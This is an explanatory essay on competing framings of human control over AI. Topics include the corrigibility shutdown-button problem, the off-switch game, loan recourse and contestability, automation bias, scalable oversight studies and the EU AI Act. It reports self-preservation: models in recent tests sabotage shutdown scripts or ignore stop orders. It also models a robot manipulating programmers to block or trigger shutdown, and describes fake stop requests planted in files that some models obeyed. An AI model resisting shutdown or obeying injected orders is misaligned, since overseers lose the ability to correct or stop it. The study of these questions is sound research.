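The technical work that followed was about interfaces, training and ways to identify who was responsible, including the Delft philosophers' conditions of tracking and tracing. It mostly assumed that a weapon would stop if the right person sent a stop command in time. An enemy might jam the signal, but the weapon itself would not resist the command.

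### The shutdown button

In the existential-risk framing, developers hold control over a system's goals and whether it keeps running. They need that control most after they discover a mistake. They have lost control once the system can stop them from correcting it, even if it has behaved perfectly until then.

Omohundro had argued in 2008 that even a chess robot would resist being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and studied the simplest correction, a button that shuts the system down. The system's goal should meet five requirements:

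- It gives the system a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
- It gives no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It gives no reason to press the button or to get somebody else to press it.
- Any new systems that the first one builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, the system does its normal job as well as it can.

An obvious approach is to award points for the normal job if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is how many points to award for shutting down. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by working, and its programmers will press the button half the time. It could distract them, which would lower the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which would raise it to 90%. Either trick takes time, so the robot would then earn only 9 points if it went on working. Its expected scores are:

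| Points for shutting down | Do neither | Distract the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down earns nothing, the robot does best by distracting the programmers so that they don't press the button, but if it earns 20 points, the robot does best by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something dangerous. The robot has no reason to interfere only when the two outcomes are worth the same. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, too low a reward for shutdown gives the robot a reason to prevent it, and too high a reward gives it a reason to cause it.

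A robot that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair its safety measures, or at least report the fault. None of the proposals they examined met all five requirements, and they described the problem as "wide-open".

They also rejected simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a capable system would then search for tricks that the penalties did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil, instead of redesigning the toaster.

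This research was for people worried about superintelligence, but MIRI announced in *New paper* (2014) that an "AI & Ethics" workshop had accepted it, at a time when the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics mattered less.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much the underlying argument proves. He points out that a system may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, and that staying switched on might help with one goal and conflict with another. His example is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions make systems noticeably worse at their jobs, so developers need to know how likely resistance to shutdown is before adopting them. This is a fair objection to treating resistance as inevitable,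 but it is less reassuring about systems whose developers are unsure what goals they have given them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) continues this work with a way to rewrite a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. The method worked in two simple simulated worlds, one testing shutdown and the other a change of goal. Language models also showed much less of the unwanted behaviour when told to pursue a rewritten goal while coding.

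### The off-switch game

A year after the corrigibility paper, Stuart Russell and three colleagues tried to give a machine a positive reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, before the person can stop it. It can propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

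Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at a rate e, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, so a robot would override anyone who made mistakes more often than that.

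The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting for a person with error rate e would be worth 9.5 − 10e, so it would defer only to someone who made mistakes less than 5% of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and wrote that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". They assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concluded that, with people of limited rationality, a machine will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what they want.

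The difficulty arises when a machine is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty would not be enough. They imagined a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, with programmers who expected to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine might be open to learning whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

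The game also gives the person the final say only while the machine calculates that their judgment will improve the expected result. The weapons campaigners could hardly accept that condition. Article 36 wanted a commander to have the final say because an attack is a human responsibility.

### Changing or contesting a decision

The ethics framing is about control for people who are subject to a system's decisions but neither built nor operate it. They usually want this control after the system has made a decision. They lack it if they cannot find out why the system decided as it did, show that the decision was wrong or change it.

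Computer scientists made the most progress on one part of control, which they call recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defined it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things they can act on, such as debt but not age.

A hypothetical lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. Applicants start with 15 points, gain one for each year of age and 10 for having a savings account, and lose one for every $100 of debt. Ana is 30, owes $500 and has no savings account, so she has 15 + 30 − 5 = 40 points. Paying off her debt would raise her score to only 45, but opening a savings account would raise it to 50. Ben is 22, with a savings account and no debt, so he has 15 + 22 + 10 = 47 points and can't reach 50 until he turns 25.

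Ustun and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the easiest change a person could make to get approval, excluding impossible ones such as becoming younger or owning half a credit card. If no such change exists, the program proves it. A lender could run it on a sample of customers before using a model to find out how many people are in Ben's position. The lender could also include Ana's options in her refusal letter. American law already requires lenders to explain the principal reason for refusing credit, but the customer may still not know what to do next.

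Recourse gives Ana a way to satisfy the lender's rule. It doesn't help her if the lender has applied the rule wrongly, for example because she has a savings account that is missing from its records. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) puts the difference in terms of time, since recourse changes a future decision and contesting one changes a past decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards:

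- Its data about the person are wrong.
- It ignored information that would have changed the result, such as a signed contract for a well-paid job.
- Other models that are just as well supported would have approved the person.

The usual explanations of a model's behaviour are weaker evidence. For example, an explanation might show that Ana would have a better chance if she asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about somebody like Ana, but doesn't show that the model is wrong about Ana herself.

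Freiesleben and colleagues found that research on contesting decisions had fallen far behind research on recourse. They mainly blame the lack of a formal definition, but also mention that technical researchers may be uncomfortable with legal concepts and that companies have little incentive to hand over evidence against themselves. As with fairness metrics, the part of the problem that fitted familiar mathematics advanced first, in this case recourse, where the customer has to adapt to the system.

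Neither kind of control would necessarily help a group that a system treats badly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that individuals should have a right to evidence, but accepts that this right cannot replace structural changes. Ana can correct her own file, but that would not change a rule that disadvantages everyone in her neighbourhood.

### Access to dangerous abilities

In the security framing, companies and governments want control over who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. They try to establish it before release, and they lose it when an attacker gets past the safeguards, steals the model or builds something equivalent. A company could have excellent control in this sense over a model that turns down Ana's loan application, while Ana has no control over the model at all.

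### Automation bias

The off-switch game depends on how often people make mistakes when supervising a machine. Psychologists had been studying these mistakes for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. They call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily "automation bias."

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice from a machine, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not warn them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes experiments, published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999, in which people performed flying tasks with an automated aid. Participants checked their other instruments less when they had the aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a 2020 study, dermatologists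 became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

The bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice can reduce the bias, but it removes much of the time the machine saves.

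The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. She called this an "irony of automation". Bode and Watts later described much the same problem among operators of air-defence systems.

### What scalable oversight research took from this

This bears on scalable oversight, the problem Christiano posed in his 2015 proposal. Since 2016 researchers have suggested several ways for AI to help people supervise AI. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In another method, a model points out flaws in a second model's work. These methods work only if people can tell good arguments and criticisms from bad ones, yet most of the research did not start from automation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation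 bias*, wrote that researchers had "rarely investigated" such biases in this setting, although other fields had studied them extensively.

Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI model was usually but not always right. Before talking to the model, participants answered about 55% of the questions correctly. Trusting it raised their accuracy to 71%, but trusting it completely would have raised their accuracy to 75%, the score the model would have achieved alone.

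This differs from an encouraging experiment in 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that some participants had probably succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and leaving the rest to the model. That works only while people know things that the model does not. In their own experiment, showing people the model's arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong, which is when a supervisor is most useful.

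Google DeepMind researchers combined the two fields more deliberately in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which called overseeing advanced AI with AI's help "fundamentally an HCI problem" (HCI is human-computer interaction). Human raters checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, while an AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

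Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways to help the raters. Showing them the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the checker too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found helped when the checker was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters became more experienced, this evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse.

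A much broader test a year later was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions covered bias, deception by models and unsafe plans by AI agents, so they drew on both ethics and safety research. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, and an AI model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

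No method for choosing between the two answers proved reliable, and on average the methods did slightly worse than using the better source alone. People also made different mistakes when they had help from AI. In one version, the model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a reason. The groups' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. Their accuracy in judging detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, but on the questions about bias it was more than 30 points higher with help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of the help.

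These figures show why a supervisor's average accuracy can be misleading. On the questions that the model got right, the groups were right about 76% of the time without help and 84% with it. Suppose the person in the off-switch game allows good actions and blocks bad ones at those rates. Without help, waiting for the person is worth 0.6 × 7.6 − 0.4 × 6.3 = 2.04, just above the 2 points for acting immediately. With help it is worth 0.6 × 8.4 − 0.4 × 7.9 = 1.88, so the robot would no longer wait. (The raters were answering questions, not approving a robot's actions, so this is only an illustration.)

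Ideas have also come from AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, has turned to the people who supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human prevents accidents. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises important actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses help train the system. The user of an AI agent may now have to fill all three roles while doing their own work.

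Mitchell and colleagues argue that this wears people out. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and those who rely on agents for long enough may lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. If companies then train models on the users' approvals, the models learn from careless supervision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate supervisors, give them practice without AI and deliberately slow down important decisions. Their argument draws on earlier studies, many of them about other kinds of automation, so it does not show how fast such skills decline among people who supervise agents.

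Influence has also run in the other direction. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that looks for security flaws relies too readily on another program's reassurances, and tests remedies borrowed from experiments on people. Such overreliance matters because companies increasingly use one model to check another. Other researchers study how to supervise models that may not cooperate.

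### The European Union's oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act combines several of these ideas. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that companies use to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the rule covers discrimination as well as accidents.

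The article also names automation bias. Companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and calls the Act's recognition of human fallibility vague. Awareness is also a modest goal, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still did worse than the model alone.

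*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents its framework for oversight as partly a response to Article 14. Its 20 authors draw on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

They propose at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist would correct mistakes in individual reports. The system's developers would watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients. A compliance officer could use patients' reports to demand that the developers retrain the system. The second layer helps detect bias because a radiologist looking at one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that the software misses more bleeding in one group than in another. The third gives patients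 some influence, but only through the compliance officer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives control to an overseer, not to the person affected by a decision. That person's right to contest some automated decisions comes mainly from the EU's data protection law. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military purposes, so the people who did most to popularise "meaningful human control" got no rule on weapons from it.

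### Do models stop when told to?

By 2025 researchers could test whether a stop button would stop real models, and the results were messier than either side of the theoretical argument had predicted.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, in some cases by sabotaging the program that would have shut them down. When the models were instructed to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4.

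The models might have been trying to finish the maths. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this with a similar set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shutdown procedure immediately in only 7% of 1,000 attempts. When researchers warned it beforehand that it should comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it reached 100%. It stayed at 100% even when they told the model they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

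The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A reader objected that this was the original worry in another form, since Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct either. Clear instructions can override a system's reasons for avoiding shutdown, but developers would have to anticipate every situation in which those reasons might arise. The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but fairly weak evidence about how more capable systems would behave on longer tasks with less careful instructions.

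In October 2026 a larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), addressed another source of confusion, a model's inability to tell who was asking it to stop. The study inserted requests to stop into records of agents' work and gave the models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, a co-author, had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that expects to do better if it keeps running will try to prevent shutdown. The experiment is therefore clearly connected to the concern about extinction.

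Across 63,000 tests, the seven models usually stopped when told to. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate for any model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download. Some models explained that they had nearly finished. When one received a budget warning that included an order to stop, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they are consistent with the models trying to complete their tasks.

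Without the check, Qwen's rate of non-compliance on the second set of tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. A model that is suspicious of everybody is hard to control, but ignoring an unverified order can be sensible, because a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests to stop in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

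The corrigibility paper did not need to consider whether a stop request was genuine, because only the programmers could press its hypothetical shutdown button. Soldiers have always had to consider this, since an enemy could send a false order to cease fire. Authentication solves part of the problem for AI agents too. But on the recordings of real developers' work, about three-fifths of the cases of non-compliance came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

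### The questions each framing opened

The table shows which questions about control each of the four framings brought to researchers' attention and which it initially left to others.

| Framing | Questions about control it opened | Questions it left aside |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Who has the time, information and authority to decide on an attack? Who answers for mistakes? | Could a system have reasons to resist an order? How could inspectors verify a ban? |
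| Existential risk | Will a capable system accept correction or shutdown? How can people supervise work they cannot fully check? | Who may give the order to stop? How well do tired or trusting supervisors perform? Can the people affected object? |
| Bias and injustice | Can people find out why a system decided against them, and change or contest the result? Do its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups? | Might a system resist correction? How can anyone contest a decision too complex for people to follow? |
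| National security | What could an attacker do with a model, and do the safeguards hold? | Can people contest harmful decisions in ordinary use? Who oversees the companies and governments that control access? |
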